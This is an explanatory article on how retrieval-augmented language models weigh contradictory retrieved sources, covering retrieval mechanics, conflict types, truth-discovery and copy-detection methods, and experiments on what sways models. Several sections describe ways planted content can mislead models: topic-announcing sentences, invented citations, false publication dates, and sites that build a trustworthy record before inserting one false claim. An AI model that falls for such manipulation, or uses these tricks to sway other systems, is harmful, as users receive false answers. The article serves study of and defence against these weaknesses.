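# How language models weigh retrieved sources that contradict each other

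## How contradictory documents reach a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and some of the facts in that writing end up stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameters are an unreliable source for recent or obscure facts, so assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have search modes, which fetch documents for the user's question and add them to the model's input so it can answer from them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

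The documents come from many authors, and they often contradict one another. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, gathered 1,814 real questions with about ten web paragraphs each, and 57.2% of the questions came with explicit contradictions. (A benchmark is not a random sample of what people ask, so the rate in everyday use may well differ.)

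Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The search returns a government register of bridges, which gives 1932, and two travel blogs, which both give 1934. The model has to write one answer from these three passages.

### From question to answer

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two parts, a retriever and a generator. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question came in, the retriever turned it into a vector as well, and scored each chunk by the inner product of the two vectors, a single number that is larger the better they match. The top five or ten chunks went on to the generator, a language model that read the question joined end to end with a chunk and wrote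 an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ one of the $k$ retrieved passages. The last factor is the probability that the generator writes $y$ after reading $z$. The factor before it is the retriever's weight for $z$, which comes from the match score.

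So the better a passage fitted the question, the more it influenced the answer. Training pushed the retriever towards passages that helped produce right answers, but every passage came from Wikipedia, and the system had no separate measure of how much to trust a source. On the bridge question, a chatty blog post titled "When did the bridge open?" could easily outweigh a terse line in a register.

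Most current systems paste all the retrieved passages into the model's input, one after another, and leave the model to deal with any contradictions. In the experiments in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), each search result entered the input as a single run of text containing the web address, the page title, the search engine's snippet, the publication date if there was one, and the part of the page most relevant to the question. Commercial products work similarly. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, the company's model, Claude, searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and receives a result with an address, a title, the page's content and its "page age". Anthropic explains that the basic version of the tool puts every search result into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account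 at one time. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs code to filter out irrelevant material, but a false page about the right subject is still relevant and can pass through the filter.

Nothing in this format gives the register's "1932" more weight than a blog's "1934". The address and title form a source label, the name or domain to which the input attributes a passage, and the model has to interpret that label as it does the rest of the text. If the model favours the register, it does so because it learned some association in training between official-looking names and correct facts. A developer can also add an instruction about which sources to prefer. The default prompt in *LiveBrowseComp*, a 2026 test of models that search, included an instruction to prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and good journalism. But that instruction is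 text too, and the model still has to work out which passages qualify. The search tool supplies the address, but whoever wrote the page chose its title, so that part of the label is easy to fake.

With an ordinary search engine, the reader compared sources by looking down a list of links and deciding which to open. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model now makes this comparison.

Cutting pages into passages can create contradictions that the full pages do not contain. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues got snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that these were dates of different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car.

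### Search agents

In the simplest arrangement, software runs one search and the model answers from the results. A search agent is a language model that chooses its own queries, reads the results, and decides when to stop and answer. Products of this kind are usually called "deep research". According to *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025), Google launched one in late 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025.

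*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, describes the loop as follows. After $t$ searches, the agent has a history $H_t$ containing the question, all its queries so far and all the text they returned. Given $H_t$, it either searches again, which adds the new query and its results to the history, or stops. Once it stops or uses up its search budget, it answers from the history.

The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had one tool that returned up to ten search results with snippets and another that opened a page and summarized it with a view to a goal the agent had stated. They could take up to 250 steps. *DeepStress* (2026) found that the number of searches differed greatly between systems, and between low-effort and high-effort settings of the same GPT-based agents.

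The loop matters for contradictory documents because the agent partly determines which documents it sees. If it finds both 1932 and 1934 given as the year a bridge opened, it can look for a newspaper from the week of the opening. That would be primary evidence, meaning the record or observation that settles a question rather than a report that restates an answer. It can also search for "bridge opened 1934" and collect more pages that give 1934. A page summary written for a particular goal may well leave out the footnote with the date's source.

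Documents arrive in the same form with the loop as without it. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes a procedure in which software appends each result to the running text between a pair of tags. The tags mark the text as a search result but do not indicate whether it is true.

### Conflict with the model's memory

A retrieved passage can also contradict what the model stored in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a common division into conflict between context and memory, conflict within memory (the same question, phrased differently, gets different answers), and conflict between pieces of context. Conflict between documents is the last kind, in which two or more retrieved passages support incompatible answers to the same question. It can arise even when the model has no stored answer, which is probably the case for a question about a minor bridge.

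A model's stored answer can affect which of two contradictory documents it accepts. *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that fitted what they had stored. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models two conflicting sources in different languages. The models picked the correct source more often when the language of the question prompted a correct stored answer, but when it prompted a wrong one, they could disregard correct evidence in the other language.

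A model's memory also tends to hold only one side of a dispute. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree and put them to 32 models without any documents. The best model recalled both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and just one for nearly all the others. Recall of both accounts correlated, unsurprisingly, with the number of documents supporting the rarer one. If most websites repeat 1934, the two blogs may start with an advantage unrelated to their quality.

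### Why documents disagree

Passages can differ without any of them being wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor with the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false. A model will drop a correct answer if it looks for the single best source, and will repeat the false one if it reports everything it finds.

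Differences in definition produce similar cases. Some pages date Mother Teresa's birth to August 26, 1910 and others to August 27. In the test by Pan and colleagues, models that knew both dates typically explained the second as her baptism, which she regarded as her true birthday. Sources also conflict when the facts change and old pages stay online, or when a later report corrects an earlier one. For example, an early account of the New Zealand parliament's first vote on same-sex marriage had 78 members in favour, and a later article had 80. Some people also publish false information on purpose. Careful editing does not remove every contradiction. *WikiContradict* (2024) consists of 253 cases built from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged.

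Cattan and colleagues sorted contradictions between retrieved sources into five types and specified how a good answer should handle each. They then had experts label 458 queries, each with its Google results, to create the CONFLICTS benchmark.

| Type | Queries | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? ("10th April 1912" and "April 1912") | Answers plainly, without hedging |
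| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? (it depends on the city) | Combines the partial answers, without staging a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Are humans fundamentally good or evil? | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Gives the most recent figure, and may mention older ones |
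| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Leaves out the inaccurate source |

In the first two types, the passages are compatible, so the model has to recognize that rather than weigh the sources. Passages about different people with the same name, as in the Michael Jordan case, also belong in this group.

When sources conflict because some are outdated, a model needs to weigh them by date. General reputation can mislead here, since an ordinary news item from last week should outweigh an excellent reference work from 2022. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this type of conflict from misinformation. The conflict is one of time if every passage was true when it was written, and misinformation if some passage was never true.

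Source credibility matters most when the conflict comes from misinformation. This type covers any source that is likely to be false, misleading or inaccurate, even if the error is an honest mistake. The wrong date in the Prison Break example, May 30, 2017, is the day the season ended, so it looks like a mix-up.

The third type in the table combines matters of opinion with questions that have an answer. No source can settle whether humans are good, so a neutral summary seems right. But Cattan and colleagues also include contradictory research findings, such as those on whether paracetamol works better than placebo. That question has an answer, and a large, careful trial ought to count for more than a small one. A summary that gave the two equal space would be neutral but somewhat misleading. Even on matters of opinion, Cattan and colleagues want the model to present the *authoritative* perspectives,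 so it still has to judge which sources to include.

Only five of the 458 queries fell under misinformation, which the authors attribute to search engines pushing poor and misleading pages out of the top ten results. They also chose the queries from existing datasets and warn that the proportions do not reflect what search engines return in general. Given these limits, much ordinary disagreement probably requires working out what each passage is about, while a smaller share requires choosing whom to believe. That smaller share would grow wherever somebody is planting false pages.

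Yang and colleagues add inferential conflict, which the five types leave out. In this type, two lines of reasoning start from the same patient's records but reach different diagnoses because one misapplies a rule of thumb. Checking the faulty step would help much more than knowing who wrote each line of reasoning.

The retrieved passages aren't labeled with the type of conflict, so the model has to infer it from the same passages it is trying to reconcile. The best model tested in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identified the type correctly for 70% of the CONFLICTS queries.

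In the bridge example, the model has to check whether the passages really conflict before weighing them. There may be two bridges with the same name. Or the bridge may have opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934, in which case all three passages are right. The age of the pages matters little, because an opening date does not change. If both years refer to the same opening of the same bridge, at least one of them is wrong, and the model has to consider the quality of the sources.

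### Reliability, credibility and provenance

Source reliability is how often a source's claims are correct. One could measure it for the register by comparing a hundred of its opening dates with newspapers of the time and counting the matches. The same method would work for each blog.

Source credibility is how believable a person, a rating service or a model judges the source to be. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on how people judge information. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, for instance that governments keep careful records. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report, such as a recommendation from a local historical society. Ideally credibility matches reliability, but the two can differ. A clerk may have typed the register from a faulty list, and one of the bloggers may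 be a retired bridge engineer who checks everything. A model that sees three passages and their labels has cues to credibility but no direct access to anybody's track record.

Provenance is where a claim originally came from and which reports it passed through. It can differ between claims on the same page. If the second blogger took the year from the first, the second post is a copied report, one that reprints or rewords an earlier report without adding a new observation, and the two blogs count as one source for the year. If one of the posts reproduces the front page of a local newspaper from opening day, that front page is primary evidence and would deserve more weight than the register's entry, even if everything else on the blog were careless.

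Experimenters can vary these properties separately. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) changes a source's verified history while keeping the current claims fixed. In a separate manipulation, it changes whether the reports point to distinct original records or to a shared one. Web pages seldom make this information explicit. Few bloggers mention where they found a date, so a reader who sees the date 1934 twice usually cannot tell whether two people looked it up or only one did.

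## How disagreeing sources should be weighed in theory

Anyone who knew how reliable each source was, and which sources had copied from which, could calculate exactly how much to believe each answer. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in finding out those two things.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1934. A source of reliability $r$ gives the right year with probability $r$, so it gives 1932 with probability $r$ if the bridge opened that year and $1-r$ if it opened in 1934. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a report of 1932 multiplies the odds of 1932 by the ratio of these probabilities, $r/(1-r)$.

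When sources make their mistakes independently, each report multiplies the odds in turn. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

$$\log \frac{P(1932 \mid \text{reports})}{P(1934 \mid \text{reports})} = \log \frac{P(1932)}{P(1934)} + \sum_{i \text{ gives } 1932} \log \frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \; - \sum_{j \text{ gives } 1934} \log \frac{r_j}{1-r_j}$$

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, or how strongly one favored 1932 before reading any source. Each source adds $\log(r/(1-r))$ to the log-odds of the year it asserts. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proves that such a sum is exact when the errors are independent, the error rates are known, and the grouping of sources meets a technical condition.

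Suppose the register is right 90% of the time, each blog is right 60% of the time, and 1932 and 1934 start out equally likely. The register multiplies the odds of 1932 by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each independent blog multiplies the odds of 1934 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

| Reports giving 1934 | Their combined factor | Result against the register |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent blogs | 1.5² = 2.25 | 4 to 1 for 1932 |
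| Six independent blogs | 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 | About 1.3 to 1 for 1934 |
| Six copies of one blog | 1.5 | 6 to 1 for 1932 |

Five independent blogs, with a combined factor of 7.6, would not quite outweigh the register. Six copies of one post carry no more weight than the post itself, so they are weaker evidence against the register than two independent blogs.

A plain vote gets the two-blog case wrong. So does a vote that weights each source by its reliability, because the blogs' combined weight (0.6 + 0.6) exceeds the register's 0.9. Wu shows that each source's weight must be proportional to its log-odds contribution. Any other weights rank some cases in the wrong order, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

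A source with a reliability of 0.5 adds nothing, since it does no better than a coin flip. A source below 0.5 is useful if it gets a negative weight. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a result that even very bad sources help when weighted this way. For example, if a blog usually picks the wrong year when choosing between 1932 and 1934, its choice of 1934 is evidence for 1932. It is never safe to assign a reliability of exactly 1, because the source would then get infinite weight and no amount of contrary evidence could correct it.

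Even prior odds were a simplifying assumption. If construction began late in 1931 and similar bridges took three years to build, one might start with odds of 3 to 1 for 1934, which would reduce the register's lead over the two blogs from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3. Pasternack and Roth (2010) criticised the fact-finding algorithms of the time for ignoring such knowledge and proposed a way to add it in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*.

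A source's silence can also be evidence against a claim. Wu gives an example in which a claim has a prior probability of 20%, and each source asserts it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two out of three sources assert the claim, its probability is about 39%, but if two out of six do, it is about 0.1%. This reasoning applies only to sources that had occasion to make the claim and didn't. As Wu points out, a page that the search never returned doesn't count as silent, so retrieval systems usually can't use this kind of evidence.

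### More than two possible answers

Dates usually have many possible wrong values, and this changes the result more than one might expect. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derive the score for a question with one true answer and $n$ equally likely false ones. A source then contributes

$$\log \frac{n\,r}{1-r}$$

to the answer it gives, which reduces to the earlier rule when $n = 1$. With ten possible wrong years, the register's factor rises from 9 to 90 and each blog's from 1.5 to 15. Two independent blogs now have a combined factor of 225 and beat the register by 2.5 to 1. Two careless people who work separately will seldom land on the same wrong year, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right.

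The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the wrong years are equally likely. The paper notes that an outdated value, or one that resembles the truth, may turn up more often than other errors, and it extends the model to allow for this. If the bridge carries a plaque from a 1934 repair, both bloggers could easily have made the same mistake without reading each other. This is closer to the two-answer case, so the register should outweigh them. The two sides tie when there are four equally likely wrong years. A larger $n$ also makes undetected copying more harmful, because the model counts each copy as independent agreement and gives such agreement more weight as $n$ grows.

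### Copies and shared errors

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that agree on a yes-or-no question, each with reliability 0.7. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that they are right is 0.70. If they are independent, it is about 0.845. The reports can be worded identically in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports and their reliability will give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

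Most real cases lie somewhere between a copy and an independent report. Suppose $k$ people estimate the length of the bridge. Their errors follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of their estimates has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the $k$ correlated ones are worth:

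$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Six reports with $\rho = 0.5$ are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent reports. Adding more such reports can never raise this above $1/\rho$, which is two here.

Bara shows how the ceiling arises. If everyone reads the length off the same old drawing, each report contains the reader's own small error plus the drawing's error. Adding readers averages out their own errors but not the drawing's, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from the drawing. In Bara's simulation with $\rho$ at 0.5, combining 32 such reports as if they were independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 38% of the time.

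The formula is exact for normal errors but approximate for yes-or-no reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three count as 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.88 under the formula. At 0.6, they count as 1.27, compared with 1.36. The formula slightly overstates their weight but is close enough for a rough answer. If the six blogs had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.7 blogs, and the register would still be favoured by about 4.5 to 1.

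Counting each origin once is right for verbatim copies, but it discards evidence when several reports from one origin contain separate observations. Shao and colleagues tested two simple rules in a setting with two sources that each issue three reports. One rule used only the first report from each source, and the other treated all six reports as independent. Using all six came closer to the exact probability at correlations of 0 and 0.3, while using only the first reports came closer at 0.6 and 1. The better rule therefore depends on the correlation, which a reader of web pages usually doesn't know.

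Tracing where each report came from helps, but it doesn't settle whether the reports are independent. Bara notes that two reports with no recorded source in common can still share errors, for instance when both depend on an earlier document that neither mentions. Two bloggers might consult different newspapers that both printed the same press release.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

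A source's reliability, such as the register's 0.9, has to be estimated, which is easiest when the source has a visible track record. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then update on the record. After $c$ correct and $w$ wrong reports, the estimate is $(c+1)/(c+w+2)$. A source with 8 out of 10 reports correct gets 0.75, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 0.79.

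In this model, two separate observations from the same source provide less than twice the evidence of one. For the source that was right 8 times out of 10, one report multiplies the odds by 3, but two agreeing reports multiply them by 7.5 rather than 9, because the source may be less reliable than its short record suggests, which would make both reports less reliable.

Most websites have no marked record. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement among sources, with no answer key. Yin, Han and Yu introduced an early method, TruthFinder, in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). The methods differ in their arithmetic, but a typical one runs as follows:

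1. Give every source the same reliability, say 0.8.
2. From these reliabilities, compute the probability of every candidate answer to every question.
3. Reset each source's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The loop works because correct sources give the same answer, while independent mistakes differ from one another. If a register and several hundred blogs give dates for overlapping sets of bridges, the true dates will recur, and the loop may estimate the register's reliability at 0.9 and a given blog's at 0.6 without anyone checking the dates in a newspaper archive.

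Li and colleagues illustrate this with three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Two sources list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and one lists Hawaii, and in the paper's table truth discovery picks Hawaii. The example makes the method look better than it is. The Hawaii source shares three answers with one of the Kenya sources, and each of these two shares exactly one answer with the other Kenya source. Because the two agree with the other sources equally often, a loop that starts from equal scores can't favor either one without outside information. Li and colleagues do report that even a small set of known answers can improve the results, and that equal starting scores tend to make the outcome depend on the majority.

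In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages, and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. They wanted an alternative to measures based on links, which mostly capture popularity. Many gossip sites, for example, rank highly on links without being reliable.

Their main difficulty was that the extraction software made far more errors than the pages contained. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, but five extraction programs together report each nationality twelve times. Their model therefore estimates the accuracy of the pages and of the programs separately, so that a program's misreading doesn't count against an accurate page. The same distinction matters for retrieved snippets, as the Toyota dates showed.

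### When the majority copies one error

The loop relies on agreement as a sign of truth, but sources that copy each other can agree on a false claim. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two false stories that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which five sources, S1 to S5, list the employers of five computer scientists. S1 lists every employer correctly. S4 and S5 copied from S3, with occasional errors.

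| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS | MIT |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc (wrong) |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Truly correct | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
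| Matches the majority | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | |

The sources start with equal scores, so the first pass is a simple vote, which gets three people wrong. The second pass scores the sources against those answers. S3 and S4 look perfect and S1 looks poor, so the next pass gives the copied errors even more weight. TruthFinder eventually accepted all of S3's answers, despite a damping factor meant to allow for possible dependence between sources.

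*Integrating Conflicting Data* addresses this by looking for copying at the same time, using shared mistakes as evidence. Two independent sources will often both give the true answer, because there is only one, but they will rarely give the same false answer. With the paper's settings for real-world data (a 20% error rate, 100 possible false values, and copiers that copy 80% of what they list), one shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. One shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and one disagreement divides them by 5.

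The method starts with no information about which answers are false. In the example, it initially estimates a 0.87 probability of copying between S1 and S2 also, because they agree on three people out of five. But S3, S4 and S5 agree even more, so their combined weight falls well below three votes. The answers that S1 and S2 share then win, and the estimated probability of copying between those two drops below 0.2. By the fourth round, all five employers are right. By the eleventh, S1's estimated accuracy has risen from 0.52 to 0.97 and S3's has fallen from 0.53 to 0.40, its true value.

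The improvement was smaller but clear on real data. The researchers took the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy only | 79% |
| Allowing for copying only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Estimating the sources' accuracy helped here even without checking for copying. But in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy and ignored copying did worse than a plain vote. The most-copied bookstores were also not reliably accurate. A plain vote among only the top ten was right for just 58% of the books.

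The method is also more vulnerable to a source that rarely lies than to a large group of liars. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one leader could not change a single answer. Four falsifiers were enough to change one answer when the leader was accurate about everything else and the others copied it only 80% of the time, which made them look more independent. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers. A site could therefore build up a good score on uncontroversial facts and then use it to get one false claim accepted.

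Comparing every pair of sources also takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Based Trust* treats its sources as independent and notes that detecting copying among billions of web sources was still an open problem in 2015.

### What a reliability score leaves out

Most of these methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything, but the bridge register may have excellent opening dates and an unreliable list of architects. Li and colleagues describe methods that give a source a separate score for each topic or type of fact. This is more realistic but leaves less data behind each score, and data are often scarce already. The software behind *Knowledge-Based Trust* could extract only one fact from each of more than a billion pages. *Knowledge-Based Trust* dealt with this by pooling pages from the same website, which assumes that those pages are about equally good. A language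 model with ten passages about one bridge has even less to go on, because it sees one claim from each source and has no pattern of agreement to learn from. It would need scores calculated beforehand from a much larger collection.

Li and colleagues note that detecting copies through shared mistakes becomes ineffective when many sites copy a good source, because the copies share few errors. This does little damage while the source is right, but on the rare occasion when it is wrong, its copies can look like independent confirmation.

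The true answer may also be missing from every source. If the bridge opened in 1933 but the sources give only 1932 and 1934, no weighting of them will produce the right year. With ten possible wrong years, the formula for several answers assigns a total probability of less than 3% to the years that no source mentioned, and divides it equally among them. Some questions have no correct answer, such as the date of death of someone who is still alive, and others have several. Obama was born in Honolulu, in Hawaii and in the United States, but a method that assumes only one answer is correct will treat these as contradictory.

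A source's record is only a proxy for the quality of a particular claim. Strictly, Bayes' rule depends on how much more likely this exact passage would be if its answer were true than if it were false, and the passage's contents bear on that directly. Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth apply this idea in *Content-driven Trust Propagation Framework*, where they judge free-text claims partly by the quality of the relevant content. Suppose the opening-day newspaper front page in the earlier blog post is dated 1934. If scans like that are genuine and correctly dated 99 times in 100, the post multiplies the odds of 1934 by 99 instead of 1.5, and it outweighs the register by 11 to 1.

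## How relevance, writing style, citations and dates sway models

Researchers test which features of a passage sway a model by changing one feature and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### The ConflictingQA experiments

Much of this research goes back to *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024). They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question, typically a few hundred words. The resulting dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs in the version for the model LLaMA-2 Chat. It leaves out web addresses, publication dates and headings, so models receive only the text.

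The model read one paragraph that supported Yes and one that supported No, and had to answer in a single word from those two alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. For a paragraph $p$ that supports Yes on question $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{n\in N_q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}\bigr]$$

where $N_q$ is the set of opposing paragraphs and $f$ is the model's answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. Wan and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and kept only paragraphs that had faced at least five opponents.

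In four of the five models, a paragraph's win rate rose clearly with its similarity to the question. GPT-4 was the exception, though its result rests on only 38 paragraphs. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. Positive or negative tone and perplexity each had a small effect that varied between models. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so fluent, predictable text scores low.

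These correlations can't show what caused a paragraph to win, so the researchers also edited the paragraphs that supported Yes, mostly by having an early Claude model rewrite them. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph.

| Edit | Longest run of words shared with the question (average) | Win rate compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Open with "The following text is about the question: ..." | 6.9 | Higher |
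| Rewrite the text around the question | 5.1 | Higher |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | 3.6 | Higher |
| Add sentences with keywords from the question | 2.5 | Higher |
| Add more information on the general topic | 2.5 | Similar or lower |
| Add contact details for an invented author | 2.4 | Similar or lower |
| Add scientific references | 2.4 | Similar or lower |
| Make the text more confident | 2.2 | Similar or lower |
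| Make the text more objective | 2.2 | Similar or lower |
| Make the text more technical | 2.0 | Similar or lower |

The first edit is the most troubling, because a sentence announcing the topic is no evidence for either answer. If a blogger opened a post with "This text is about when the bridge opened", a model could give the post more weight relative to the register.

Some of the other results reflect less badly on the models. A sentence that makes the answer obvious helps even a model that is only identifying what the passage asserts. The early Claude model was asked for the scientific references but not told to find research that supported the text, so a careful reader might have ignored them too. The objective rewrites could also weaken a passage's claim. One original said landlines were "probably more secure" than cell phones, but the rewrite said only that they "may" be.

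Later work on real web pages confirmed the finding about references but found that relevance mattered less. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, paired claims from fact-checking sites with passages from Google and Bing, 5,490 pairs in all. They measured how far each passage moved a model's probabilities towards the verdict it supported. In Llama 3.1 8B, this movement correlated only weakly with references to outside sources and with word overlap between passage and claim. Overlap had mattered more in an older dataset that relied partly on machine-written passages.

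The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Hagström and colleagues showed the model one passage at a time, whereas Wan and colleagues made it choose between two. Both also used models that are now well behind the best ones. Still, similarity to the question probably predicts less on messy real pages than the edits suggest. Hagström and colleagues found that a passage's influence was more strongly linked to its source. Passages from fact-checking sites moved the models more, perhaps because these articles address the claim directly and make several arguments.

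Asking a model what persuaded it doesn't help much. When Wan and colleagues had models rate each paragraph's credibility from one to five, the ratings bore little relation to the win rates. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a larger successor with 1,635 questions and about nine documents for each. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on 26% of the 200 questions tested, compared with 11% for a random guess among nine documents.

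### Citations, real and invented

A citation in a passage deserves weight if the cited work exists and supports the claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested whether the cited work's existence affects how models respond. They attached real citations to some of about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and invented citations to others. Seven models responded to the claims, and another model judged whether each response contained false content. The test had no opposing passages, so it measures how a citation affects a model's response to a single claim.

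Invented citations raised error rates on true claims by 22 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 in GPT 5.4 mini, 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3 to 10 in the other four models. Real citations also raised these error rates in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points.

Invented citations increased errors on false claims by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, as one would expect if a citation lends authority. But they reduced those errors by 7 to 14 points in Llama, Claude and GPT, the three models whose errors on true claims increased most. Khurana and colleagues describe the harm to true claims as a failure under "authority pressure". Suspicion seems a better description for these three models, since the citations apparently made them more likely to reject a claim whether it was true or false.

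Suspicion of the citations may have been justified, because half of them, both real and invented, came from a different field than the claim. A real article on an unrelated subject supports a claim no better than an invented one, so the small difference between the results for real and invented citations doesn't show how models treat a real article that backs the claim. In some cases, the models did respond to whether the citation matched the claim's field. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims when the citation was also legal, and on 36% when it came from another field.

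The journal's prestige had almost no effect. Error rates differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers of journals, in no consistent order, and the citation's year changed them by at most 2 points. The citation's format mattered more, changing error rates by 4 to 17 points. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful format for six of them.

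Models that reason at length before answering can still be swayed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added authoritative-sounding statements to wrong answers, then had such models judge the answers. The models became more susceptible on factual questions, but their accuracy on questions of preference stayed fairly stable and rose by 8% on one dataset.

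A model could check a citation by looking it up, but the results so far are poor. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search judged whether each of 100 bibliographic entries was valid. Half were invalid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model reached 56%, but only because it rejected nearly every entry, including 88% of the valid ones.

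Citations also sway people, though people seem to notice when one doesn't fit. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), a citation in a chatbot's answer raised readers' trust rating by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citation was chosen at random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

### Newer facts and newer timestamps

A newer page deserves more weight when the answer can change, such as which team a hockey player is on, but not when it is fixed, such as the year a bridge opened. Even for facts that change, a page's date can mislead, because fixing a typo may reset the "last updated" date without updating the facts.

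In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied reranking, a step in which a language model reorders search results by relevance before another model answers from them. They had seven models each rank 100 passages per query. They then put a false "Published on" date in front of every passage and had the models rank the list again. The top passage was dated 1926, and each passage below it was dated one year later than the one above, ending with 2025.

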